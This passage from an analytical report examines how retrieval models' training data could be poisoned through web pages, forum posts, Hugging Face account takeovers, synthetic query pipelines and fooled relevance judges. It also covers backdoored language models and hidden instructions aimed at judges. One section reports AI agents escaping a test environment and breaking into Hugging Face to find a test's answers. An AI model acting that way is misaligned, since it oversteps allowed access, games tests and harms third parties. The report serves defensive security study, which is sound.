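To guard against altered downloads, Carlini and colleagues proposed that datasets include a cryptographic hash of every image. This short code changes if the file changes at all, so downloading software can reject any image that doesn't match. Six datasets adopted the idea. However, the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites often resize or recompress images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

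*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* suggests that Wikipedia's snapshots copy articles in random order over a longer period. It estimates that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a malicious edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The paper offers no equally practical solution for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with and no editor to undo a change. It raises the possibility of trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites.

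The domain attack mostly doesn't work on finished datasets of text pairs, because these usually contain the text itself. Changing a web page doesn't alter the copy already in LightOn's collection, for example. But the attack could work on a fresh crawl. The buyer of an expired domain takes over addresses that may already be on crawlers' lists, and would control both halves of the pair, unlike in the image attack. This is an inference, since Carlini and colleagues did not test text pairs.

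The Wikipedia attack applies more directly to embedding models. E5's training data included 24 million pairs that joined Wikipedia headings to the text below them, and developers also use Wikipedia articles as seed documents for synthetic queries. But the attack would have failed against E5 because it used an old version of Wikipedia. Hashes would not help in either case if the attacker planted the text before the dataset's creators collected it, because the hash would match the planted version.

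### Accounts, votes and moderators

The Wikipedia study also provides the best available figures on how long planted text survives. Of the edits to the English Wikipedia in 2021 and 2022 that were eventually reverted, volunteers undid about half within five minutes, roughly two-thirds within an hour and 90 per cent within a day. The figures exclude misleading but well-written edits that nobody noticed, so subtle changes probably survive longer on average.

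There appear to be no comparable public measurements for Reddit or Stack Exchange. On Reddit, even prompt moderation may not keep a planted comment out of the data. A comparison of Reddit data tools (Xpoz, 2026) describes a free archive, apparently Arctic Shift, that captures new posts within seconds. If the archive doesn't update its copies later, the monthly dump could include a comment that a moderator removed after an hour, and might record its starting score of 1, which would satisfy E5's rule.

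The number of posts an attacker can add without standing out varies greatly between sites. E5's 60 million Reddit pairs covered 56 months, or slightly more than a million pairs a month after filtering. A thousand planted comments in one month would be about 0.1 per cent of that, and the attacker could spread them over any number of communities.

Stack Overflow received only 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). A thousand planted questions would equal more than two-thirds of that July total and might attract attention. An attacker could instead answer some of the site's millions of older questions, though a burst of new answers on one subject might also be noticed. The decline could also help an attacker, since fewer active users may be left to vote down a poor answer.

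Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle on either site, because accounts are free and a language model can write the posts. It is harder to get votes from other people, a normal-looking account history and enough time. At ten minutes each, 250 careful answers would take one person about 42 hours. That would be enough if retrievers, like the language models in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, need only a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples. If an attacker needed 0.01 per cent of E5's pre-training data, or 27,000 pairs, the work would take 4,500 hours and they would have to automate it. Automated accounts would be more likely to share patterns that a site could detect.

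An attacker who owns a website avoids votes and moderators, but has to pay for a domain and hosting, and a crawler has to find the site and copy enough of its pages. The developer may then apply its own checks. IBM, for example, reviews the licensing and sensitivity of its data and screens it for personal information and profanity. Those checks would not flag a polite page about kettles that recommends one brand.

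### Known attempts to influence training data

Stack Exchange, a widely used source of training data, experimented in 2025 with adding bogus entries to its own data dumps as watermarks, which can help a company trace where its data goes. According to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)*, the June 2025 dump contained such entries. Volunteers published a list of the known ones and had found none in the December dump when they released it.

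One user compared complete dumps of several smaller sites and found added posts but no other tampering, according to comments preserved in *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*. Another pointed out that if the company had altered fewer than 50 existing posts, people probably wouldn't have come across them. Comparing a suspicious dump with other copies wouldn't expose an outsider's planted answer, because it would be a genuine post on the live site and appear in every later copy.

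After Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users also tried to keep their writing away from AI companies by changing their answers in protest. The Verge's *Stack Overflow is feeding programmers’ answers to AI* reported that moderators restored the originals and the site barred users from deleting answers. Removing useful text, as the protesters did, is easier to notice than adding more of it.

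Outside the forums, researchers have accused the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, of mass-producing articles partly so that AI models will absorb them. It is hard to tell whether this works through training, because a chatbot that repeats one of the articles may have found it through a live web search. That would make the campaign closer to index poisoning.

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that anyone had already poisoned image datasets through expired domains and found none in LAION-400M. In an older dataset they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was showing advertisements in place of the original images. There appears to be no public case of an outsider planting pairs to influence a retriever. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a planted forum answer can look exactly like an honest recommendation.

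## Can someone alter the public datasets that many retrievers share?

Developers rely on a fairly short list of public datasets for fine-tuning. The most common are MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one article), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs). An attacker who altered one of these could affect many models during fine-tuning, when each training pair has more influence.

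MS MARCO alone supplied 47 per cent of Nomic's fine-tuning pairs. According to *Granite Embedding Models*, IBM fine-tuned its 2025 models on the other four but left out MS MARCO because its terms allow only research use. Leaving it out also happened to protect those models from any direct tampering with MS MARCO.

### How a dataset reaches a developer

Microsoft, Google and several university groups published the original datasets. Developers often can't use the files as they are because some datasets lack hard negatives. For MS MARCO, human assessors looked at a few passages from a basic search system and marked the relevant ones, but Microsoft did not publish the passages they rejected. Someone else has to find hard negatives, and many teams download a bundle that already includes them.

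One such bundle is the training collection for BGE, a family of embedding models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its retrieval part combines 15 datasets with a total of 1.6 million pairs. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, corrected some of its labels at the University of Waterloo and published the result. A pair from MS MARCO passes through these hands on its way into a model trained on the Waterloo version:

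| Who handles the pair | What they do |
|---|---|
| A searcher and a web author | Write the question and the passage |
| Microsoft and its assessors | Select candidate passages and mark the relevant ones |
| BGE's developers | Combine MS MARCO with other datasets and supply about 25 hard negatives per query |
| The Waterloo team | Drop eight of the 15 datasets, have two OpenAI models check the hard negatives, and convert the files to another format |
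| Hugging Face | Stores the new version and serves it to anyone who asks |
| The developer | Downloads it and trains a retriever |

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from LG AI Research, also started from the BGE collection but corrected its labels with different language models. An altered pair in the BGE collection could therefore turn up in both the Waterloo and the LG versions.

Copies of the same dataset seldom match exactly. The BGE collection has 485,823 pairs from MS MARCO, 703 more than Nomic used. It has 58,568 pairs from Natural Questions, about 300 fewer than Long and colleagues had in their grammar-error experiments. Ordinary processing, such as removing duplicates, can easily explain these differences. But developers who are used to such differences have little reason to investigate a few hundred extra pairs.

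Some teams depend on fewer outside parties for their training data. IBM, for example, used an in-house embedding model to find its own hard negatives, choosing them from the 100 highest-ranked passages for each query. It still depended on the original publishers for the questions and correct passages.

### Contributing bad data before release

An attacker can no longer contribute to the five datasets above, because their publishers had released them all by 2019. Before then, an attacker could have published a web page or edited a Wikipedia article and hoped that an annotator would choose a passage from it. An attacker with a temporary job as an annotator could have done more with less effort, and without technical skill, by repeatedly choosing passages that favoured one company or point of view.

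Such a pair would have reached nearly every model trained on the dataset, since all later copies come from the first release. It would also have a real human label. The only trace might be a pattern in the publisher's annotation records, which outsiders usually can't see.

New datasets still offer this opportunity. Cesarano and Monperrus (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026) point out that a website or data supplier can change its content without announcing a new version. The change then enters the dataset unnoticed unless the people collecting it record what the source looked like at the time. However, an attacker has to guess which new dataset will become popular, and most never have nearly as many users as MS MARCO.

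### Taking over an account or an abandoned name

Hugging Face keeps each dataset in a repository, a folder that records every change and the account that made it. Someone who obtains a maintainer's password or access token (a code that lets software act for a user) can upload an altered version under the maintainer's name. Until somebody reverses the change, everyone who downloads the current version gets the altered data, but copies downloaded earlier are unaffected. The change also leaves a dated entry in the repository's history, which the real maintainer may notice.

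Users sometimes publish their tokens by accident. In its report on the July 2026 intrusion described below, OpenAI writes that one of its AI agents found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Two months earlier, other agents had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. There is no sign that any of these accounts maintained a retrieval dataset. Finding a leaked token may take almost no effort, but getting a particular maintainer's token could require phishing, malware or a long wait for a leak.

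Taking over an abandoned name is easier. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again and upload different files at the old address. If the owner moved the files to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location until someone recreates the old address. Software that still uses the old name then downloads the attacker's files, and developers may not notice any interruption.

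Unit 42 researchers tested this on models by registering abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed, which let them run their own code on both companies' systems. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared, but Unit 42 reported that the underlying problem remained.

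Datasets use the same account names as models, so the method would probably work on them too, although the researchers did not test this. The most likely targets are converted copies that students or small teams uploaded before closing their accounts, rather than official releases. The attack would reach only projects that still use the old name, and a careful user could spot the recreated repository by its recent creation date.

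### Tampered copies and attractive new datasets

An attacker can also publish a lookalike dataset instead of altering the real one. The best-known demonstration of a lookalike upload involved a language model. For *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on a test of toxic language differed from the original model's by only 0.1 per cent.

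The demonstration did not show that the false name would fool anyone. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, and that people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that most of those people probably knew about the experiment. Hugging Face lets organisations verify their identity by proving they control a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that few had done so. Users therefore had no easy way to tell a genuine but unverified organisation from an impostor.

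The Gupta Log (2026), a blog, describes a test in which its author kept a deliberately poisoned code dataset on Hugging Face from October 2025 until April 2026. By the author's count, users downloaded it 2,400 times. The author says Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of the author's report. Nobody has confirmed the story, and the author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data. If the story is accurate, the dataset came down only because its creator reported it.

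An attacker may be able to hide poisoned data better in a useful new dataset than under a familiar name. The Waterloo team corrected a bundle of 680,000 pairs, which raised a small retriever's average score on 16 BEIR datasets from 50.8 to 51.5, and a larger one's from 50.4 to 51.8. An attacker could make similar corrections, report a real improvement and hide poisoned pairs among the rest. Poisoning 0.01 per cent of a bundle that size would take only 68 pairs.

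A competent researcher could do this with some computing power and perhaps several weeks of work. The attacker could not control how many developers adopted the result, but adoption can be quick. The Innsbruck team, for example, trained on LightOn's collection within three months. The poisoned pairs would stay public, so anyone could compare them with the original datasets.

### Breaching the host

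An intruder with enough access to Hugging Face's systems could in principle alter any dataset stored there. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of those systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset. When the company's software processed the dataset, flaws in its code let the intruder run code on an internal machine. The intruder then stole credentials and moved into several groups of servers over a weekend.

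Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are apps that users host on the site. At that stage, the company did not know whose agents were responsible and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with its usual safeguards reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment. They apparently broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face published more details on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents accessed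 five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and the company reported no effect on other customer-facing datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its descriptions of the datasets and of how long the campaign lasted.

According to OpenAI's own report, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to one group of servers. They also changed a private copy of Hugging Face's source code and submitted the change for review, but the change never became part of the running software. The agents used public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen files, which is different from altering the pairs in someone's training set.

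An agent used signing material stolen from Hugging Face to forge an access token and download a private file from a user's account. If an intruder could forge a token that also allowed uploads, they could change a dataset in its owner's name without taking over the account. Neither company has reported such a change.

Breaking into a large host used to require a skilled team, and it still requires far more than opening an account. But the security company Elastic describes the agents' route through the system as familiar, and Hugging Face warns that autonomous tools make long, complicated attacks cheaper to run. The agents were after test answers and made thousands of noisy attempts, which helped Hugging Face detect them within days and reconstruct what they had done. Someone who wanted to change a single dataset could leave far fewer traces. In an earlier breach, in 2024, Hugging Face suspected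 that an intruder had obtained some of the secrets stored with users' Spaces, according to Dataconomy's *huggingface was hacked* (2024).

### What checksums, pinned versions and signatures catch

Carlini and colleagues proposed using checksums, which are hashes of files, for image datasets. If a publisher lists a file's checksum on its own website, a developer who downloads the file elsewhere can confirm that the copy is exact. But adding hard negatives or converting the format also changes the checksum, so Microsoft's checksum for MS MARCO can't show whether the Waterloo bundle has been tampered with.

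For a bundle, a developer could instead look up each query and its correct passage in the original dataset. This should expose a planted pair or a reworded passage. It would not help with hard negatives that another team added, because the original contains nothing to compare them with.

Pinning a version means requesting one exact saved state of a repository, identified by a code that depends on its contents. If an attacker later changes the dataset or takes over its name, the pinned request returns the old data or fails. Unit 42 recommends pinning for models, along with keeping a checked copy in storage the developer controls. A developer who pins a version that has already been altered will keep downloading the altered data.

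A publisher can sign a release with a secret key, creating a signature that anyone can check. An impostor can't forge that signature, and neither can someone who breaks into Hugging Face if the publisher keeps the key elsewhere. However, an honest publisher will also sign a poisoned dataset if it doesn't know about the poisoned pairs.

| Attack | Original publisher's checksum | Version pinned before the attack | Original publisher's signature |
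|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data contributed before release | Misses it | Not possible | Misses it |
| Stolen account | Catches it, if the publisher lists the checksum elsewhere | Catches it | Catches it, unless the attacker also has the key |
| Recreated abandoned name | Catches it, if a record of the checksum survives | Catches it | Catches it |
| Tampered copy under another name | Catches it in an exact copy, but can't check a repackaged one | Doesn't apply | Catches it, if the developer insists on a signature |
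| Breach of the host | Catches it, if the checksum is stored elsewhere | Normally catches it | Catches it, if the key is stored elsewhere |

Bundled datasets are especially difficult to certify because they have several sources. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that current systems for certifying where software came from can't represent AI data and models with many sources in different organisations. The BGE collection has 15 sources for retrieval alone. A signature from each team in the chain would identify who handled the data, but would not show that every step was correct.

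No one appears to have published a count of how many retriever developers use any of these checks. The thousands of projects that Unit 42 found suggest many programmers download models by name alone, and the same habit would leave datasets exposed. Hugging Face's repositories already support pinning, so developers can use it with very little effort.

### How closely do people read the data?

None of these checks can detect bad data in the first release, so someone would have to inspect the pairs. Thakur and colleagues had language models do this for the BGE collection to find false negatives, which are passages that answer the query but that the dataset treats as wrong. GPT-4o-mini checked the hard negatives for each query, and the more expensive GPT-4o rechecked the queries where GPT-4o-mini had found a problem. Human assessors judged a sample of 670 queries and negatives, and agreed more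 often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Pairs with at least one false negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 326,301 | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 3,577 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 4,756 | 6% |

The shares are calculated from the team's counts. The paper's text gives a lower figure for MS MARCO, 56 per cent, but by either figure more than half of the pairs contained an error. Researchers had pointed out the problem of false negatives by 2021, and developers kept training on this data.

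Such a high error rate could make an attacker's changes hard to notice. Someone who wanted a retriever to rank a critical review lower could add it as a hard negative for searches about the product, and training would push the review's embedding away from those of the searches. A person who found the pair would probably assume it was an honest mistake. No experiment has tested this attack, and a relabelling study might correct the label without detecting the attack, since these studies look for misplaced negatives.

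These methods offer much less protection against a poisoned correct passage. Thakur and colleagues left the correct passages alone because human assessors had chosen them. Choi and colleagues' method goes further and uses the correct passage as the standard for judging the others. A language model extracts an answer from each passage, then ranks the answers. The method relabels a negative as an additional correct passage if its answer ranks above the original passage's, removes it from the training set if its answer ranks lower, and keeps it as a negative if it contains no answer.

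The ranking instructions require any passage placed above the original to agree with it. Suppose the original was planted by an attacker and claims that only one brand of descaler is safe for kettles. A page on descaling with vinegar would have to rank below it, and would then be dropped from the negatives because it contains an answer. Another page that made the same false claim more directly could be marked as a second correct passage. The model is also instructed to prefer factually accurate answers, which might stop the second page from moving up, but no step removes the planted passage. This is an inference from the method, which its developers designed to correct mistakes rather than stop attackers.

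Developers don't always notice when a whole dataset makes their model worse. When Thakur and colleagues removed ELI5, a set of Reddit questions and answers, from their training collection, their retriever's average score on 14 BEIR datasets rose from 51.9 to 52.5. Keeping only seven of the collection's datasets raised it to 52.9, with less than half the training pairs. They discovered this by removing one dataset at a time and retraining the model, which few teams have a reason to do for widely used data.

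Image datasets have had more serious problems with data that nobody had looked through. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images and captions that was already being used to train image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the models derived from the collection. A developer who found poisoned pairs in an old retrieval bundle would have the same trouble working out whom to warn.

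## Can an attacker steer training queries that a language model writes?

For Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues replaced scraped pre-training pairs with synthetic ones, so a planted Reddit reply could not enter that stage as a ready-made pair. But a language model wrote the search queries about existing documents, many of which probably came from the web. An attacker could try to influence those queries through the documents, the language model, its prompt or the model that checks the results.

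### From a document to a training pair

Zhang and colleagues took their seed documents from the multilingual text that Alibaba had used to pre-train its Qwen3 language models. They turned each document into a search pair in four steps:

1. A retrieval model searches Persona Hub, a library of fictional characters, for the five most relevant to the document.
2. A language model picks the character most likely to be interested. It also picks a type of question, such as keywords or a yes-or-no question, and a difficulty: high school, university or PhD.
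3. Qwen3-32B writes a query from that character's point of view. The prompt sets the length and language, and asks for a query that could be used to find the document.
4. The query and the document become a training pair.

With synthetic data for other tasks, such as matching translations, this produced about 150 million pairs for pre-training. For the second stage, the team took a random sample and kept the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That left about 12 million, which they combined with about 7 million labelled pairs. Synthetic data therefore made up about 63 per cent of the second stage, where developers traditionally relied on human labels. Without synthetic data, the smallest model's average on a multilingual benchmark fell from 64.33 to 61.21.

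The 0.7 threshold is easier for a planted page to pass than E5's consistency filter, because it doesn't compare the page with other passages. A planted page on a subject with many pages, such as weight loss, would have the same chance as one on kettles. The language model also writes its query just after reading the document, so the query will usually be close to the document.

### How the 2026 pipelines differ

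IBM used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has published, to write questions and answers about passages from Wikipedia or the collections of MIRACL, a multilingual retrieval dataset. According to *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models*, the prompt included a few examples, and BM25 supplied ten hard negatives for each query. A language model then removed negatives that were actually relevant, and afterward scored how much each query resembled one written by a person. Neither check was designed to find problems in the passage itself.

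*Bekko Embedding* (Tateno, 2026) used two language models to write about 160 million queries. The larger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote about 39 million, including 29.4 million about the English Wikipedia. A small model trained for the purpose wrote the other 120 million or so, many about pages from FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text. To imitate real searches, Tateno had the larger model make some queries ambiguous and put typing errors in others. Nobody has tested it, but training on these queries could partly protect against a backdoor like Long and colleagues', which linked faulty queries to faulty passages, because the embedding model would also see many faulty queries paired with clean text.

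The passage paired with a query in training can differ from the document that the language model read. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SYNTRA, which searches the whole collection for each new query and has a language model label the results. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) also describes pipelines that write a query first and find its matching passage afterwards. In these systems, a planted page could be treated as the correct passage for queries about other people's documents.

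Other pipelines have no seed document for an attacker to plant. *Little Giants* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to write the query, the correct passage and a hard negative from scratch. *GEM* (2026) also trains on passages written by language models. An attacker would instead have to tamper with the models, the prompts or the finished dataset.

### A planted seed document

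Suppose an attacker publishes a helpful page on descaling kettles that also recommends one brand of tablets. The table shows invented results for this page at each stage of the Qwen3 pipeline.

| Step | Result | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed document | The attacker's page | The developer's sampling |
| Choose a character | A café owner | A retrieval model, then a language model |
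| Choose a type and difficulty | Factual question, high-school level | A language model |
| Write the query | "how often should a busy cafe descale its kettles?" | Qwen3-32B |
| Filter for the second stage | Cosine of 0.82, so the pair passes | The developer's threshold |

The attacker supplied the passage, but the language model wrote the query. If the model had chosen a chemistry teacher instead, it might have written "why does citric acid dissolve limescale?", which doesn't mention the tablets either.

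This rules out several published attacks. The attacker can't put a rare string or a particular grammar mistake in the query unless the language model copies it from the page. They also can't pair the page with an unrelated query, or choose a critical review as a hard negative to lower its ranking. They can still get an aligned poisoned pair on a subject of their choice.

Clop and Teglia's attacker could pair many queries with a single document, but a synthetic pipeline may write only one query, or a few, for each page. Each resulting pair mostly teaches the retriever that pages on descaling answer questions about descaling, which it would learn from honest pages anyway. Judging from how the pipeline works, the attacker would probably need to plant many pages that mention a brand to create a preference for it.

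IBM's use of BM25 could also help the attacker. Genuine pages about descaling share many words with the café owner's query, so BM25 could select them as hard negatives. IBM's first check should remove the pages that answer the query, but if it missed some, training would push them away from the query while pulling the planted page closer.

A planted page could also contain a hidden instruction to the language model about what query to write, which would give the attacker some control over the query as well as the page. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests hidden instructions in documents that language models use to write compliance paperwork, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on a query-writing pipeline.

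#### How likely is a page to be chosen?

A planted page has no effect unless the developer samples it. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many documents they sampled from, so these numbers are only an illustration. If the developer sampled 100 million documents from a collection of 10 billion, each planted page would have a 1 per cent chance of selection, and a thousand pages would yield about ten pre-training pairs. If each pair had the same chance of reaching the second stage as in Qwen3's data, about 8 per cent, fewer than one of the ten would reach it on average.

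An attacker's odds are better in smaller collections. The English Wikipedia has roughly seven million articles, so Tateno's 29.4 million queries come to about four per article. A false statement that stayed in an article long enough to get into the snapshot would have a good chance of appearing in a training pair, although Wikipedia's volunteers make it harder to plant one.

A company that adapts a retriever to its own documents may sample an even larger share. *Simple Linear Corrections for Compression in Late Interaction* (Agarwal, Basu and Agrawal, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to write questions about 4,000 of the 19,252 page images in eight collections, so the average page had about a one-in-five chance of being selected. The same model then rejected questions that the page didn't support. The questions were used to train a small correction to a retriever's scores, with the encoder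 left unchanged, but a developer could sample documents for fine-tuning in the same way.

### The model that writes the queries

An attacker could instead tamper with the language model so that it writes biased queries about ordinary documents. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether poison in one language model spreads to another through synthetic text. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several thousand examples, 2 per cent of them poisoned. In different tests, the poisoned examples promoted Donald Trump, taught a wrong value for the mathematical constant *e*, recommended OpenAI as the best technology company, or made the model misbehave when its input contained a trigger. They then had the model answer ordinary prompts and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

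Very few did. Liang and colleagues put the share below 0.1 per cent, even in models that nearly always behaved as the attacker wanted on the subject the attack targeted. Some of their detailed results are slightly higher. One test with the false value of *e* reached 1.10 per cent, and the other ordinary attacks ranged from 0 to 0.45 per cent.

This was because ordinary prompts were seldom about the poisoned subject. In four comparisons, which used collections of 160,800 to 3.2 million prompts, between 0.00 and 0.24 per cent of the prompts were relevant to it. Liang and colleagues argue that a higher poisoning rate wouldn't help the attacker, because the attacker still couldn't choose the prompts.

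A later attack, designed specifically to spread through synthetic text, raised the share of answers with planted content to around 70 per cent in several tests. Models trained on those answers also picked up the behaviour. The attack often made the first model less reliable at doing what the attacker originally wanted. A simple detector found 87 per cent of the poisoned training examples in a crude version of the attack and 29 per cent in a better-disguised one, while wrongly flagging about 14 per cent of clean examples.

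These experiments concern language models that learn from other language models' answers, not retrievers. Unlike in those experiments, each prompt in a query-writing pipeline contains a seed document. An attacker who had poisoned the language model could also plant documents on the poisoned subject to make it come up more often than Liang and colleagues assumed. The attacker would have to both poison the model and publish web pages, but publishing web pages is much easier.

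A low percentage can also amount to many pairs. If 0.1 per cent of Qwen3's 150 million synthetic pairs carried a planted association, that would be 150,000 pairs. That could be enough to create a backdoor in a retriever if success depends on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data.

The purpose-built attack might be easier to notice in search data. A typical query is a few words long, and the same planted phrase would look odd in queries about unrelated topics such as kettles, tax law and football. IBM's check for human-sounding queries might catch these queries, and so might a count of the most frequent phrases.

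Counting visibly poisoned examples may not be enough, however. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, used a misaligned language model to write stories, code and other harmless-looking text, and filtered the results. Well-behaved models fine-tuned on this text picked up targeted social biases while largely keeping their general abilities. If a biased language model that writes queries could affect a retriever in the same way, no single training pair would look wrong. But a retriever is trained to judge whether two texts belong together rather than to imitate text, so the effect may not carry over.

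An outsider would have difficulty tampering with the query writer. Alibaba used its own model, and IBM used one from OpenAI. An attacker would have to poison such a model's training data, break into the company or persuade a developer to download an altered checkpoint. A small, free query writer like Tateno's may be an easier target, because its maintainer has fewer resources to protect it and other developers can reuse it.

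### The prompt and its examples

The prompt affects every query in the dataset, so changing it would affect more queries than planting a thousand pages. The prompt is normally part of the developer's code, which an outsider can't edit without breaking in. But the examples in the prompt may come from elsewhere, such as a public dataset or a customer.

In SYNTRA, a few examples can influence an entire dataset. A user provides a collection of documents and a handful of queries with relevant passages. SYNTRA infers what kind of search the user wants, writes instructions for generating queries and judging relevance, and improves them through small trials. It then uses the final instructions, unchanged, to produce the full dataset.

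In one case, Lyu and colleagues gave the system a question about whether paying extra on a mortgage would let someone postpone later payments. The matching passage explained why it wouldn't. The system at first treated this passage as a hard negative because it didn't help the person carry out the plan. After the example exposed this mistake, the system rewrote its instructions to count such passages as relevant, so a single pair changed the rule for labelling the whole collection.

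In this case the change was an improvement, but a poisoned example might teach a bad rule in the same way. For instance, if every correct passage in the examples recommends a product, the system might treat recommendations as part of relevance. Lyu and colleagues did not test malicious examples, but they found that refining the instructions improved a retriever's score on a medical dataset by 45 per cent compared with the first draft, so the wording can matter a great deal.

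Prompts and examples are also the easiest part of the pipeline to inspect, since a person can read them in a few minutes. Lyu and colleagues recommend that users review SYNTRA's definition of the task but do not require it. They estimate that people spent no more than about ten minutes setting up a typical task, after which the system ran automatically.

### The model that judges relevance

Language models often decide which synthetic pairs to keep, and they can agree well with people on ordinary data. In 137 of 150 cases (91.3 per cent), SYNTRA's judge agreed with a human panel on whether a document was relevant. Such a test doesn't measure how the judge would handle a passage written to mislead it.

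In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models on passages of randomly chosen words with a search query inserted into each. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26 per cent of these meaningless passages as perfectly relevant. Prompts that asked for an explanation or a more careful assessment reduced these errors, and the newer GPT-4o rarely made them. Alaofi and colleagues warn that language models' labelling mistakes could also bias the ranking models that developers train on those labels.

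Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, also found that GPT-4o resisted this kind of keyword stuffing. It almost never gave the top mark, 3 out of 3, to random passages stuffed with the query or its keywords. It did worse when they inserted an unrelated sentence at the beginning of passages that answered the query, giving the altered passages the top mark in 53.2 per cent of cases.

| Passage shown to the judge | Top mark from GPT-4o | Top mark from Llama 3.1 (8B) |
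|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage with one unrelated sentence | 53.2% | 22.6% |
| Random passage with the query inserted once | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Random passage with the query's keywords inserted once | 0.2% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o gave a rating of at least 2 to 97.9 per cent of the passages with an unrelated sentence. The 53.2 per cent that got the top mark is better evidence of a mistake, because that mark is for passages dedicated to the query, while the scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among extraneous information.

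The inserted sentence is closer than query stuffing to what a planted seed document would contain. An attacker who doesn't know the query in advance can't stuff it into the page, but can write a useful page and add a recommendation. GPT-4o's resistance to stuffing therefore offers little protection. The recommendation would also be on the same subject as the rest of the page, so it would probably be harder to spot than Tamber and Lin's random sentences.

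Similarity filters may have the same weakness. The five embedding models in the study ranked the altered passage among the top five results for 33 to 66 per cent of queries. A passage ranked that high in a large collection would probably also pass a filter like Alibaba's, although Tamber and Lin measured ranks, not cosine similarities.

More recent open models still have some trouble with inserted queries. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, the model that wrote Alibaba's queries, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the one IBM used, in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They inserted query phrases in eight languages and compared the models' relevance ratings with human judgements.

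| Judge | Overrated passages, no insertion | With query phrases | With an instruction to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 25–31% | 18–69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 30–38% | 31–62% |

The ranges cover the eight languages. The paper's text gives lower starting rates, 19 and 23 per cent. With either set of starting rates, both judges already overrated untouched passages, and the query phrases increased this error somewhat.

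Instructions to the judge did more damage but were easier to remove. When Vo and colleagues had a language model clean the passages first, the rates fell to 19–25 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 28–30 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Cleaning worked less well against natural-looking but irrelevant text, which still led Qwen3-32B to overrate up to 35 per cent of passages. The cleaning also sometimes removed legitimate content.

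The three studies used different passages and measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that newer judges can recognise nonsense and that filters can remove many hidden instructions. But even a perfect judge of relevance should accept a passage that really answers the query. To reject the page about kettles, a judge would have to assess whether the advice was honest. Chen and colleagues' pipeline comes closest to this, since it trains a model to correct synthetic examples partly for factual accuracy, but the planted page might contain no factual errors.

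### What it would cost, and who could notice

No published experiment appears to have tested this whole route on a retriever, which would mean planting seed documents or altering the query writer, generating queries, and then training the retriever on them. The estimates in the table are therefore inferences from the pipelines and the related experiments.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What it could reach | Who could notice |
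|---|---|---|---|
| Seed document on the web | A website or an account | About ten pairs per thousand pages, in the illustration above | Site moderators, if the page looks suspicious |
| Seed document in a company's collection | Permission to add documents | Possibly one in five planted pages | The collection's owners and readers |
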